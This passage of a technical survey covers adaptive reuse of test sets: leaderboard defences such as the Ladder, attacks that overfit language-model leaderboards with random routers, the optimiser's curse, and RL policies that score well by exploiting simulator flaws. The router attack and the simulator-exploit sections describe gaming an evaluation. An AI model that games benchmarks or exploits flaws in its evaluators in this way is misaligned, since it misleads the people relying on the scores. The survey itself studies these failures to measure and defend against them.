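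An attacker who knows some of the labels with near certainty can get around the Ladder. She can, for instance, get those cases wrong on purpose at first and correct a few more with each submission. Every submission then has a chance of setting a record, so she keeps receiving scores. Hardt proves that any leaderboard whose displayed scores stay close to the true test scores is open to this attack, and that its error cannot shrink faster than about n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder adds noise to both the comparison and the displayed score, and its error is of order n^(−0.4), apart from logarithms. On 10,000 cases, these rates give 4.6 and 2.5 points respectively, ignoring the constants, which are unknown. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, or three points on 10,000 cases, neutralised most of the attack.

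Hardt suspected that an error of order 1/√n was possible, and showed that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would mean progress on the general problem of answering adaptive queries. The gap between the two rates was still open in September 2026, according to Allouah and Duchi.

Participants can also cheat by opening several accounts, if the leaderboard keeps a separate best score for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, with M accounts requiring a size of order M/ε³ to keep the error within ε. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes multiple accounts useless.

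### Leaderboards with several criteria

Blum and Hardt also suggested that the Ladder might explain why ordinary test sets stay as reliable as they do. If researchers pay attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best, they are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it. Allouah and Duchi question whether this still applies, because people now compare language models on many criteria at once and disagree about how to weigh those criteria.

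Suppose three models are submitted in turn and tested on reading and arithmetic. The first gets 10% of the reading questions and 90% of the arithmetic questions wrong. The second gets 40% wrong on both, and the third gets 90% of the reading and 10% of the arithmetic wrong. A leaderboard that averages the two tasks shows a record for the second model but not for the third. For a user who counts only arithmetic errors, though, the third is the best so far by 30 points. If users can weight the tasks however they like, each model sets a record for some user, so the leaderboard gives feedback on all three.

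Allouah and Duchi call the longest possible run of such records the frontier capacity. With one criterion and a margin of ten points, it is 11. With d criteria and free choice of weights, it can grow exponentially in d. Their main theorem builds on this to show how many test cases are needed to track the best of k adaptively chosen models under every weighting, at a fixed accuracy and confidence. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of test cases is of order log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the number of test cases is of order √k, the same as for answering every query, because there are then enough weightings for each of the k submissions to set a record under at least one of them.

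For 10,000 models, log k is about 9 and √k is 100. For a million, they are about 14 and 1,000. The theorem leaves out the constants, so these figures show only how fast the requirement grows. The requirement stays at √k even if the leaderboard names only an approximate winner and gives no scores. It falls sharply if users may compare models on only one criterion at a time. The number of possible records then grows in proportion to d, and the requirement would reach √k only with about as many criteria as models.

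They also describe the Frontier Ladder, a method that comes close to the theoretical minimum. It keeps a list of past results and adds a new model's results only if they beat the list by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. It can't use only the current user's weighting, because a model that looks useless to this user may be the best for the next one. Like Thresholdout, it adds noise to the comparison and to the results that go on the list.

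Their attacks show what can happen on real benchmarks without such protection. They took archived results from four language-model benchmarks and split the questions into a set the attacker could reuse and a held-out set. The attacker picks two models that make different mistakes and builds thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every question to one of the two models. She then uses the feedback to select promising routers and combines them by majority vote into one final router.

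She gets one of two kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback shows a router's overall score only when it sets a new record. Pareto feedback shows its score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. The table gives the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest gap between the best published score and the best score on the held-back questions. It also shows how often the final router was a false winner, meaning it beat every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones.

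| Benchmark | Reused questions | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
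| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

The final router never came first on the held-back questions. The amount of feedback explains most of the difference between the two columns. On HELM Lite, the attacker submitted 32,768 entries and saw the task scores of about 13,000 routers under Pareto feedback, while under scalar feedback she hardly ever saw a record. The high scalar figure for LiveBench is probably due more to its size, since luck can affect a score on 204 questions a lot. The Open LLM comparison included only seven genuine models, which makes first place easier to reach.

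Requiring a margin of improvement, as the Ladder does, helps only partly. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point reduced false winners to 67% with Pareto feedback and to 8% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced them further but also began to hide real improvements.

All of this involves someone trying to overfit. Allouah and Duchi write that finding out whether ordinary developers run into the same problem would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models, then checking those gains on fresh questions. The researcher with the walking robot is in a similar position when she looks at distance, effort and gait and decides by whichever seems most important.

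### What the guarantees cost

The obvious alternative to all these methods is to split the test data and use each piece once. This is wasteful, but at realistic sizes it often needs less data than the theory requires for reusing a holdout. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 answers from Thresholdout, each within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The theorem's settings require a holdout of about 17 million cases, whereas using fresh cases for each query requires about 530,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, but anyone who departs from them gives up the guarantee.

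Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, call this failure to beat simple baselines a major obstacle to practical adoption. They first tightened the existing bounds. Their new bound for the method that adds bell-curve noise to every answer, tested on 5,000 cases, was within a factor of 2.5 of the error that an actual attack produced, even after 50,000 queries. That leaves little room to tighten the bound further if the guarantee has to hold against attackers. The improved bounds still need very large samples to beat splitting the data.

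Their other approach, Guess and Check, gives a good guarantee only when the analyst turns out to be harmless. Part of the data goes to any method, proven or not, that can produce an estimate and a margin of error. The program checks each estimate against a separate holdout and releases it if the two agree closely enough. Otherwise, it releases a rounded answer from the holdout and widens the margins it can certify from then on. As with SparseValidate, the proof counts the possible records of failed checks.

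In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, this method answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best previous guarantee allowed, and it beat splitting the data from about 2,000 cases upwards. In one run with 30,000 cases, only four of 40,000 checks failed. These results depend on an analyst who rarely adapts her queries. A query was adaptive only if its position in the sequence was a perfect square, which made about 200 of the 40,000 adaptive, and the researchers tuned each method's settings to this pattern. Someone who tunes a robot policy reacts to almost every result, so the method's advantage could be much smaller for her.

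Few people seem to have used any of these mechanisms regularly. Blum and Hardt wrote in 2015 that Kaggle used simpler measures. It limited how often teams could resubmit, rounded scores, and based the final ranking on private test data that had given no feedback during the competition. They had tested the Ladder only by replaying old submissions, and still hoped to see it used in a live competition.

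Medical imaging is one field where developers have a strong reason to reuse test sets, because labelled scans are expensive. In 2018 Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner proposed a version of Thresholdout for reusing a test set while a classifier changes. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Rogers and colleagues note that this version works only for two-way classification and that its guarantees require "unrealistically large" datasets.

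Results for individual questions are public for the four language-model benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, so a developer who tunes a model on them can get much more feedback than the attacker got under either of the restricted leaderboards.

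## What changes when the test is a simulator

Unlike a test set, which has a fixed number of cases, a simulator can produce new episodes for as long as computing time is available. A researcher who tunes a policy in a simulator can therefore identify lucky scores by running the best-scoring policy again on new episodes, without needing Thresholdout or the Ladder. But the new episodes come from the same program, so they repeat any mistake in it.

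### Splitting the error in two

Three numbers describe a policy π. Ŝ(π) is its measured score, the average return over the episodes that the researcher ran. V_sim(π) is the average it would get over endlessly many episodes in the same simulator, and V_target(π) is the average it would get in the target. If the outer loop selects policy π*, then

Ŝ(π*) − V_target(π*) = [Ŝ(π*) − V_sim(π*)] + [V_sim(π*) − V_target(π*)].

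The first bracket is the noise term and the second is the flaw term.

Choosing the policy with the highest score favors lucky measurements, so the winner's noise term is above zero on average. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that average is at most σ·√(2 ln k) for the best of k policies. Suppose a walking policy's return has a standard deviation of about 600 points across episodes, and the researcher runs ten episodes per policy, which makes σ about 190. For 40 policies, the bound is about 515 points. Running the winner for a thousand new episodes gives an estimate free of selection bias, with a standard error of 19 points. The bound holds even if she picks designs based on earlier scores, provided every policy gets fresh episodes. If she runs them all on the same ten seeds, she is reusing a test set of ten cases, with the risks of adaptive reuse.

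What counts as luck depends on what the researcher publishes. If she publishes the trained policy, a fortunate training seed is a real advantage, because the policy keeps whatever it learned. If she publishes the hyperparameters for others to train with, the seed's effect also belongs in the noise term.

Running new episodes doesn't change the flaw term. Not all of that term comes from selection. If the simulated gravity is slightly too weak, every gait might score 200 points too high, and the flaw term would be 200 even for a researcher who tried only one design. The part due to selection on flaws is the winner's flaw term minus the average flaw term of all the policies she trained.

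### A one-in-a-hundred exploit

Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of training into an exploit, and any exploit outscores every honest policy. The winner among k designs is then an exploit unless all k produce honest policies, so it is an exploit with probability 1 − 0.99^k. To put this in points, suppose also that honest policies score the same in the target as in the simulator, while an exploit scores 4,500 points lower in the target.

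| Designs tried (k) | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average flaw term | Ceiling on the average noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45 | 0 |
| 40 | 33% | 1,490 | 515 |
| 100 | 63% | 2,850 | 575 |
| 300 | 95% | 4,280 | 640 |

With 1,000 episodes per policy instead of ten, the figures in the last column would fall to a tenth of their current values and the rest of the table would stay the same. The 1% is an assumed value used for illustration, and the formula depends on three assumptions that often don't hold in real projects.

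If 1% of designs produce a winning exploit and training runs are independent, the chance that an exploit wins is 33% after 40 designs. But designs in one project share code and usually most of the reward function, so exploits are likely to cluster. Suppose one project in ten has a reward that makes exploits easy, with a 10% rate per design, and the other nine projects have no exploits. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that an exploit wins is about 10% after 40 designs, and further search hardly raises it. Adaptive tuning can have the opposite effect. If a gait that skids a little scores well and the researcher tries variants of it, the rate might rise from 1% to 3% after the first 20 designs. The chance at 40 designs would then be 56% instead of 33%.

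The formula also assumes that any exploit outscores every honest policy. If only half of the exploits do, the chance of selecting one after trying 40 designs drops to 18%. If exploits and honest policies have the same distribution of scores, the winner is an exploit 1% of the time however many designs are tried, so tuning does not select for exploits.

Finally, the chance of selecting an exploit falls if a researcher watches videos of the policies. If she recognises nine exploits in ten, the chance drops to 4% at 40 designs, but it is still 26% at 300. She can start with the top scorer and work down until one passes, so she doesn't have to watch every policy.

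Measuring scores more accurately can make this problem worse. Suppose an exploit has a true advantage of only 200 points over 99 equally good legitimate policies. With ten episodes per policy, the exploit wins only about one time in ten, because some legitimate policy usually scores higher by chance. With 1,000 episodes per policy, it wins almost every time. The extra episodes are still worth running for other reasons, but they make the search better at finding whatever the simulator rewards, including exploits of its flaws.

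### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call the noise term the optimiser's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it is never negative on average. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. If the estimates are unbiased, B's error averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. A's error therefore averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent of each other.

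If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average disappointment is 0.56σ for two options, 0.85σ for three and 1.54σ for ten. Equal options are the worst case. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. When that distance is σ, the average disappointment is 0.54σ and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When it is 3σ, the average disappointment is only 0.07σ. Their original 2006 paper gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ because of a mistake in the simulation, so disappointment falls more slowly than they first reported as the options move apart. For someone tuning a policy, the bias should be largest late in a project, when the remaining designs are nearly equal.

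The curse is weaker when options share the same errors. Suppose two equally good options are each as likely to be overrated as underrated, by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated 75% of the time, and the analyst will choose an overrated one. If the errors always agree, the chosen option is overrated only 50% of the time, and the bias vanishes. Similarly, if a simulator's weak gravity raises every gait's score by 200 points, the ranking doesn't change. But a slippery right foot can change the ranking because it helps only the gaits that skid on it.

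The proof does not cover the flaw term because it requires unbiased estimates, and a simulator's error for a given policy is the same in every run. We can still treat the flaw as random across designs, with a spread of σ_f. The combined spread is then √(σ² + σ_f²), and running more episodes reduces only σ. This model is reasonable for many small modelling errors but poor for exploits, which are rare and large. The 1% example is probably a better guide to exploits.

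Smith and Winkler's remedy was to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this are supposed to come from. Repeated runs can supply them for the noise term, but learning the size of σ_f requires some information about the target.

The flaw term can be large even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves this with a model fitted to unlimited data. In the example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose up to 99% of the maximum and then drops to zero at the full dose. A straight line through the origin fits this curve well, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. An optimiser that uses the line picks the full dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit but the true benefit is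 zero. Checking the choice with a second line fitted to separate data, the equivalent of rerunning a policy on fresh seeds, doesn't reveal the error because unlimited data produce the same line both times.

Bastani and colleagues then built an artificial population of refugees in which no way of matching people to cities could raise the employment rate. An earlier study's method, which fits a model of employment and then scores the best matching with that same model, gave a false gain of about 60%. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, though they warn that which kind does worst depends on the set-up. An estimate based only on people who happened to have gone to the city the new policy would choose for them was unbiased, but too noisy to be of much use. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimised a decision with a fitted model, 53 evaluated the result with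 a model of the same structure, and 35 of those used the same model. Choosing and scoring a policy with the same model also inflates results in robotics, but the sizes of these gains don't carry over, because a physics engine is built from equations rather than fitted to data.

### Searching on a fixed set of simulated scenarios

Reinforcement learning has had its own version of test-set theory since 1999, when Kearns, Mansour and Ng asked in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* how much simulated experience is enough to pick a nearly best policy from a class of candidates. Unlike an ordinary test case, which can score every classifier, a recorded episode is mostly useless for scoring a second policy, because that policy may take a different action at the first step. Running every policy separately requires simulated experience in proportion to the number of policies.

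Their solution is a trajectory tree. From the starting state, the simulator computes what happens after each possible action, then does the same from each resulting state, and so on. Any policy traces one path through the finished tree, so one tree can score every policy, just as one labelled example can score every classifier. The number of trees needed to estimate every policy's value to within ε grows as log |Π| / ε², where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. This is the same logarithm as for models fixed in advance. The guarantee still holds under adaptive search because it covers every policy in the class, including those that nobody has tried yet. Building the trees takes a lot of computation, since with two actions and 20 steps each has about two million nodes.

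Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, avoid the trees by fixing the random numbers. They draw m scenarios, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers for the simulator, and run every policy on the same m scenarios. Each policy then has a fixed score, which any standard optimiser can work on. In one experiment they used only 30 scenarios to tune a policy for riding a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away. They repeated the search ten times and tested each result on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides covered about 1.07 kilometres. The noise term was evidently small, even though the search had used the same 30 scenarios throughout.

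Ng and Jordan also give a counterexample in which a worthless policy gets a perfect score. Every action leads with equal probability to a reward of +1 or −1, so every policy is worth zero. There are infinitely many actions, and for each one the simulator assigns a different half of the possible random numbers to the bad outcome. For any finite list of scenarios, some action has none of the listed numbers in its bad half. That action scores a perfect 1, but fresh scenarios would immediately show that it is worth nothing. If the simulator used the same half for every action, all actions would get the same score. When Ng and Jordan scrambled the random numbers in a small maze task in a similar way, their method found slightly worse policies, as they had predicted.

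Both papers' guarantees compare the chosen policy with the best policy for the simulated process. If the bicycle simulator had made tyres too grippy, the theorems would still hold and the flaw term would be just as large.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Robotics has a term that seems to fill this gap. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a whole family of simulators that differ in their physical parameters, such as masses, friction and delays. A researcher draws n of them at random and looks for the policy with the highest average return over those n. The simulation optimisation bias is

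E[max over policies of the average return on n drawn simulators] − max over policies of the average return on the whole family.

The bias is never negative, because the search can fit the particular n simulators it was given, but the bias shrinks as n grows. In a toy example, a catapult stands on either Mars or Venus, and the aim is to keep the shot as low as possible. Optimising over 30 random draws of the planet left a bias of about 0.9 metres.

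Despite its name, this quantity behaves like the noise term, except that the data points are simulators instead of episodes. Drawing more simulators removes it. It measures the error in the target only if the target resembles another draw from the family, and Muratore and colleagues say nobody can guarantee this for a real machine. The name is also used more loosely. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the overestimate that arises when the training data come from a different environment than the target, which would include the flaw term.

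The 2019 experiments contain both kinds of error. The researchers trained policies in simulation to centre a ball on a tilting plate and to balance a pole on a cart, then ran them on real hardware. Policies trained on a single standard model solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial. Policies trained on many varied simulators mostly succeeded on hardware. But all the policies lost more performance in the move to hardware on the cart task than on the ball task, and the researchers suspect effects they had not modelled, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. If they are right, drawing more simulators would not have helped, because none of them included a worn gear. These failures arose in training, so they provide little evidence about how much an outer loop would add.

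### Where a protected holdout helps

Generating new test episodes from fresh seeds takes only computing time, so a researcher with a simulator has little use for a holdout that limits what it reveals. Testing each of 40 walking policies on 1,000 fresh episodes takes at most 89 hours of simulated walking, and the episodes can run in parallel. Theorems about holdout reuse don't apply because she tests each policy on new episodes.

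Thresholdout and the Ladder become useful when scenarios are scarce. A driving team may replay its policies on 500 recorded journeys, or a games researcher may test on a fixed set of levels. Once scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, these are ordinary test sets with n cases. With 500 journeys and 100 policies fixed in advance, all the scores lie within about 0.09 of their true values with 95% confidence. With adaptive tuning, the worst-case error is several times larger, and either mechanism could reduce it. Trials on a real robot are scarcer still. Each new policy needs its own trials, so the team reuses only the list of situations. Muratore and colleagues used eight starting positions for the ball, which is too few for a useful bound on even one policy.

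None of this helps detect a flaw that every scenario shares, because the guarantee that Dwork and colleagues prove for Thresholdout covers only the distribution that the holdout cases came from. If the skidding gait exploits such a flaw and scores 0.9 on both the training and held-out seeds, Thresholdout detects no overfitting and the exploit passes as perfect generalisation.

A flaw would show up if each data point were a whole environment, such as a version of the walker built by a different team on a different physics engine. A gait that depends on one version's feet would then do badly on the others. But this would take many environments. With 20 of them, scores from 0 to 1 and 100 policies fixed in advance, the ceiling on the winner's average overestimate is √(ln 100 / 40), or about 0.34. The margin that covers all 100 policies at once with 95% confidence is 0.46. Lowering the 0.34 ceiling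 to 0.05 would take more than 900 environments, and adaptive tuning would require more. Privacy also requires more noise when there are so few environments, because replacing one of the 20 can change a score by 0.05, and the noise must be large enough to hide that change.

These are worst-case figures, and 20 environments that mostly agree would give a better estimate than the bound suggests. A more basic problem is that environments are rarely drawn independently from a distribution that includes the target. Two physics engines may simplify contact between foot and floor in the same way, and a gait that exploits the simplification would pass in both.

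### Tuning that exploits no flaw

Even with a perfect simulator, a tuned score can be impossible to achieve in the target setting. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position: RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, distinguish two uses of simulators. Some researchers want the best policy for the simulator itself, as with Go or a search for faster matrix multiplication. Others use the simulator as a proxy for a setting where the agent will learn while it works, such as a data centre, where there is only one copy of the world and every mistake has real consequences.

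They argue that ordinary tuning breaks the rules of the proxy use in two ways. Each new configuration starts from a reset world, and after the search the researcher discards every run except the best. An agent in a real data centre can do neither. If judging one configuration took a month, a search over 40 would take more than three years of operation, much of it with bad settings, and all the losses from those settings would count.

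Vandergrift and colleagues give the example of Rainbow, a game-playing algorithm with 25 hyperparameters. A researcher who wants to use it as a baseline on VizDoom, a simulator based on a shooting game, might follow the original paper's procedure and tune the sensitive settings one by one. The researcher makes one copy of the game for each of these settings, resets it before trying each value for a million steps, and takes the final score from a new copy. This procedure doesn't rely on a bug, and Rainbow itself doesn't use any special capabilities of the simulator. But the resulting score is no longer a fair comparison for an algorithm designed to learn in a single run. Vandergrift and colleagues use the term exploiting a simulator for this use of resets, parallel copies and discarded runs, not for taking advantage of a flaw.

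They consider five objections. One is that the purpose is always clear from context. They answer with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own model of Minecraft. Learning a model would be pointless if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, since Dreamer could plan with the game itself. But Dreamer also trains on 64 copies of the game at once, which no deployed agent could do. Another objection is that everybody knows learning is harder in the real world. They reply that better algorithms may overcome delays or missing information, but no algorithm will produce a second copy of the world.

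Another view is that research should go as fast as it can and close such gaps later. The paper accepts this, provided that researchers report which parts of a method depend on the simulator. Some people would go further and treat any use of a simulator's special powers as bad practice. The paper replies that solving simulators has produced valuable results, as in Go and poker. The last objection is that solving a simulator is just a step towards moving a policy into reality. The paper's counterexample is the search for protein-docking molecules, where the solution is valuable in itself.

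The argument applies less to a robot whose policy no longer changes after training, a case they set aside. If the researcher with the walker ships a finished gait, only its performance in the target matters, not the falls during tuning. Someone who deploys a learning agent could also tune it beforehand in a simulator of the same data centre and deploy only the chosen settings. The discarded runs would then be harmless, but the quality of the settings would depend on the quality of the simulator, and the flaw term would apply to the settings as it does to a finished policy.

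## Studies of reused benchmarks and test sets

Researchers tuned image classifiers on the same few test sets for about a decade, which in the worst case could have made the published scores nearly worthless. Several groups have since tested old models on new data and found much less overfitting than the worst case allows, at least for image classifiers and prediction competitions. The evidence from language-model leaderboards is less reassuring.

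### New test sets for old models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They used the original image sources and copied the original labelling methods. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images from a larger collection called Tiny Images, and two graduate students on the team did the work of the original paid student labellers. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, all uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. To label them, crowd workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked out the ones that showed a given category.

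Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The model with the best ImageNet score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues compare the ImageNet drop to about five years of progress. Chance can't account for a drop that large, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point.

That leaves two explanations. Years of tuning may have fitted the models to the old test images, or the new images may simply be harder. Telling these apart requires comparing many models. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Much of the field's recent progress should then have disappeared on the new images.

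The opposite happened. The rankings barely changed, and the better models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the new scores lay close to a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points,

so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old images corresponded to one from about 79% to 88% on the new ones. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Fisher vectors, a leading method from before deep networks, lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, about as much as the best network. Arora and Zhang point to similar drops in models older than ImageNet, which nobody could have fitted to its test images.

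Recht and colleagues also showed that model accuracy depended strongly on which correctly labeled images they chose. For each photograph they recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its category. Their main ImageNet set had an average frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 they measured for the original test set, and models scored about 12 points lower on it than on the original. When they used only the photographs that workers had picked most often, the average frequency was 0.93 and the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original.

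The new set was much harder than the original, even though the two had nearly the same selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the difference to the matching procedure. Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so each measured frequency was a rough estimate. A photograph that seven out of ten workers selected might have a true frequency of 0.5 or 0.9. Poor examples were more common among the raw Flickr candidates than in ImageNet, whose creators had already filtered their images. A new photograph with a measured frequency of 0.7 was therefore more likely to be a poor example that had scored well by chance, which means the replication had itself selected on noise. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

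None of this rules out a small amount of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Harder images alone can also produce a slope above one, so a little overfitting among the later models could have lowered the slope without bringing it below one. Settling this would require new test data from exactly the same source as the old data.

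### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide data of that kind because they have both public and private test cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two sets in over a hundred competitions. If participants had overfitted the public cases, their scores would have dropped on the private ones. Arora and Zhang summarise the result as little evidence of substantial overfitting. Because both sets came from the same source, this also counts against the uniform inflation that Recht and colleagues could not exclude.

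Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that these results deeply surprised them. They had run such competitions at Kaggle, some with thousands of teams, and had expected reuse on that scale to do more harm. They have an interest in defending competitions, but their account here agrees with outsiders' accounts.

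They worried more about leakage, where the test data contain information that a model shouldn't have. In a competition to find signs of alien technology in radio telescope data, the organisers added artificial signals to real background noise. They carefully matched the averages and spread of the two, but their code computed the signals with 16-bit numbers while the background used 32-bit numbers, and the tiny rounding differences were enough to tell the two classes apart. They had also processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps in place, so competitors could predict the labels from the timestamps.

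A model that relies on rounding differences would do equally well on public and private cases if the organisers had prepared both in the same way, but it would be useless on a real telescope. This is the dataset version of a simulator exploit, and comparing public and private scores can't detect it. The Kaggle study is therefore good evidence that ordinary competitors select little on noise, but it provides almost no evidence about how much they select on flaws in the data.

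### Why reuse did so little damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that people keep testing nearly the same model. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about a photograph. This happened for 85% of photographs on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of photographs and wrong about the same 4.7%.

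Similar models offer fewer chances to get a high score by luck, so testing a hundred near-copies of one model is not equivalent to taking a hundred independent draws. Suppose two equally good classifiers are both right or both wrong on 85% of 50,000 photographs. Only the other 15% can separate their scores, so luck typically produces a difference of about 0.17 percentage points. With 62% agreement, it would be 0.28 points.

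Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models, fixed in advance, someone could score on ImageNet and still be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of its true value. The usual union bound gives about 257,000. Using the measured similarity between models raises this about fourfold. The number rises to about 100 million if they assume that some photographs are easy for every model and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues accept that it isn't exactly true, but they expect the real limit to be even higher, because models also tend to make the same mistakes on hard photographs.

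Models produced during tuning are also similar to each other. When Mania and colleagues trained 320 versions of one network on CIFAR-10 with random settings, the versions agreed much more than chance would predict. So did designs found by a program that searches adaptively for good networks. Twenty of these designs, averaging 96.8% accuracy, agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 93.8% if their mistakes had been independent. For adaptive tuning, though, their theorem requires similarity among all the models the researcher might have ended up with, most of which were never built.

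Recht and colleagues suggest a related reason. Researchers only test models that standard training produces from a fixed training set and that do well on that set. These are a tiny fraction of the models that a network's parameters could represent. Arora and Zhang's recipes for ImageNet models fit this explanation, since each is only a few hundred bits long.

Feldman and colleagues' proof suggests that ImageNet's many categories may also help limit overfitting from test-set reuse. Arora and Zhang reply that part of this work concerns an unnatural distribution of data, so its implications for real photographs are unclear. The number of categories can't be the main explanation for CIFAR-10, which has only ten and showed no sign of diminishing returns.

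Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers act like the Ladder, responding only to clear improvements. This is plausible for a field that publishes records, but Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour it over the explanation that researchers have a limited choice of models. Zrnic and Hardt propose that researchers make little use of old results, which would limit how much luck can build up, but Arora and Zhang consider this untestable. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects. The evidence doesn't allow a more precise answer, and only the similarity between models has been measured directly.

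### Tuning on the test set on purpose

In the replication studies, researchers inferred overfitting from how published models fared. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured it directly by deliberately tuning on test data 1,200 times. Researchers also do this in practice. For example, GLUE, a set of language tasks, keeps its official test labels secret, so the developers of the language model BERT chose settings and random restarts on the development set, and papers commonly report results on that set too.

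The experiment used five benchmarks, with eight network architectures on each. Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for every architecture.

1. They drew new training, validation and test sets from a common pool of data.
2. They picked 30 configurations at random, including the learning rate and the random seed, and trained a model with each.
3. They chose one model by its validation score and another by its test score, from the same 30.
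4. They subtracted the first model's test score from the second's.

That makes 36,000 trained models. The difference in step 4 can't be negative, because the second model has the best test score of the 30. Both models should do about equally well on new data, so the average difference is a fair estimate of how much tuning on the test set inflates a score.

In the table, a tie means that both ways of choosing gave the same test score, nearly always because they picked the same configuration. The ranges cover the eight architectures. MNIST-1D consists of small artificial signals modelled on handwritten digits. The last three benchmarks are GLUE tasks in which a model predicts whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from the other (RTE) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

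| Benchmark | Ties | Average gain from test-tuning | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 41% | 0.7–1.6 points | 1.8–2.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0.1–0.2 points | 0.2–0.3 points |
| MRPC | 13% | 1.0–1.6 points | 1.2–1.4 points |
| RTE | 26% | 1.3–2.8 points | 1.8–2.7 points |
| CoLA | 20% | 0.2–0.9 points | 0.8–1.0 points |

The inflation was small but statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. It appeared after only about three configurations on most benchmarks and about 13 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and MRPC, the average gain was below the run-to-run standard deviation in 20 of 24 cases, and all four exceptions were on MRPC. The inflation was also well below the ceiling on what choosing the best of 30 models could produce. RTE has about 509 test cases, so a score near 68% has a standard error of about 2.1 points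 and the ceiling is about 5.4 points, roughly twice the largest gain there.

When every architecture was tuned the same way, the rankings hardly changed. They were identical on three benchmarks. MRPC and CoLA each had one neighbouring pair swap places, and in both cases the two architectures were too close to separate.

Comparing the gain from test-tuning with run-to-run variation understates its harm, because that variation goes in both directions and averages out, while the gain always favours whoever tunes on the test set. On MRPC, DeBERTa averaged 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% with honest tuning, but RoBERTa averaged 87.1% with test-tuning. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, they would have taken first place. Fregonara and colleagues call such mixed comparisons unfair and want researchers to report test-tuning openly.

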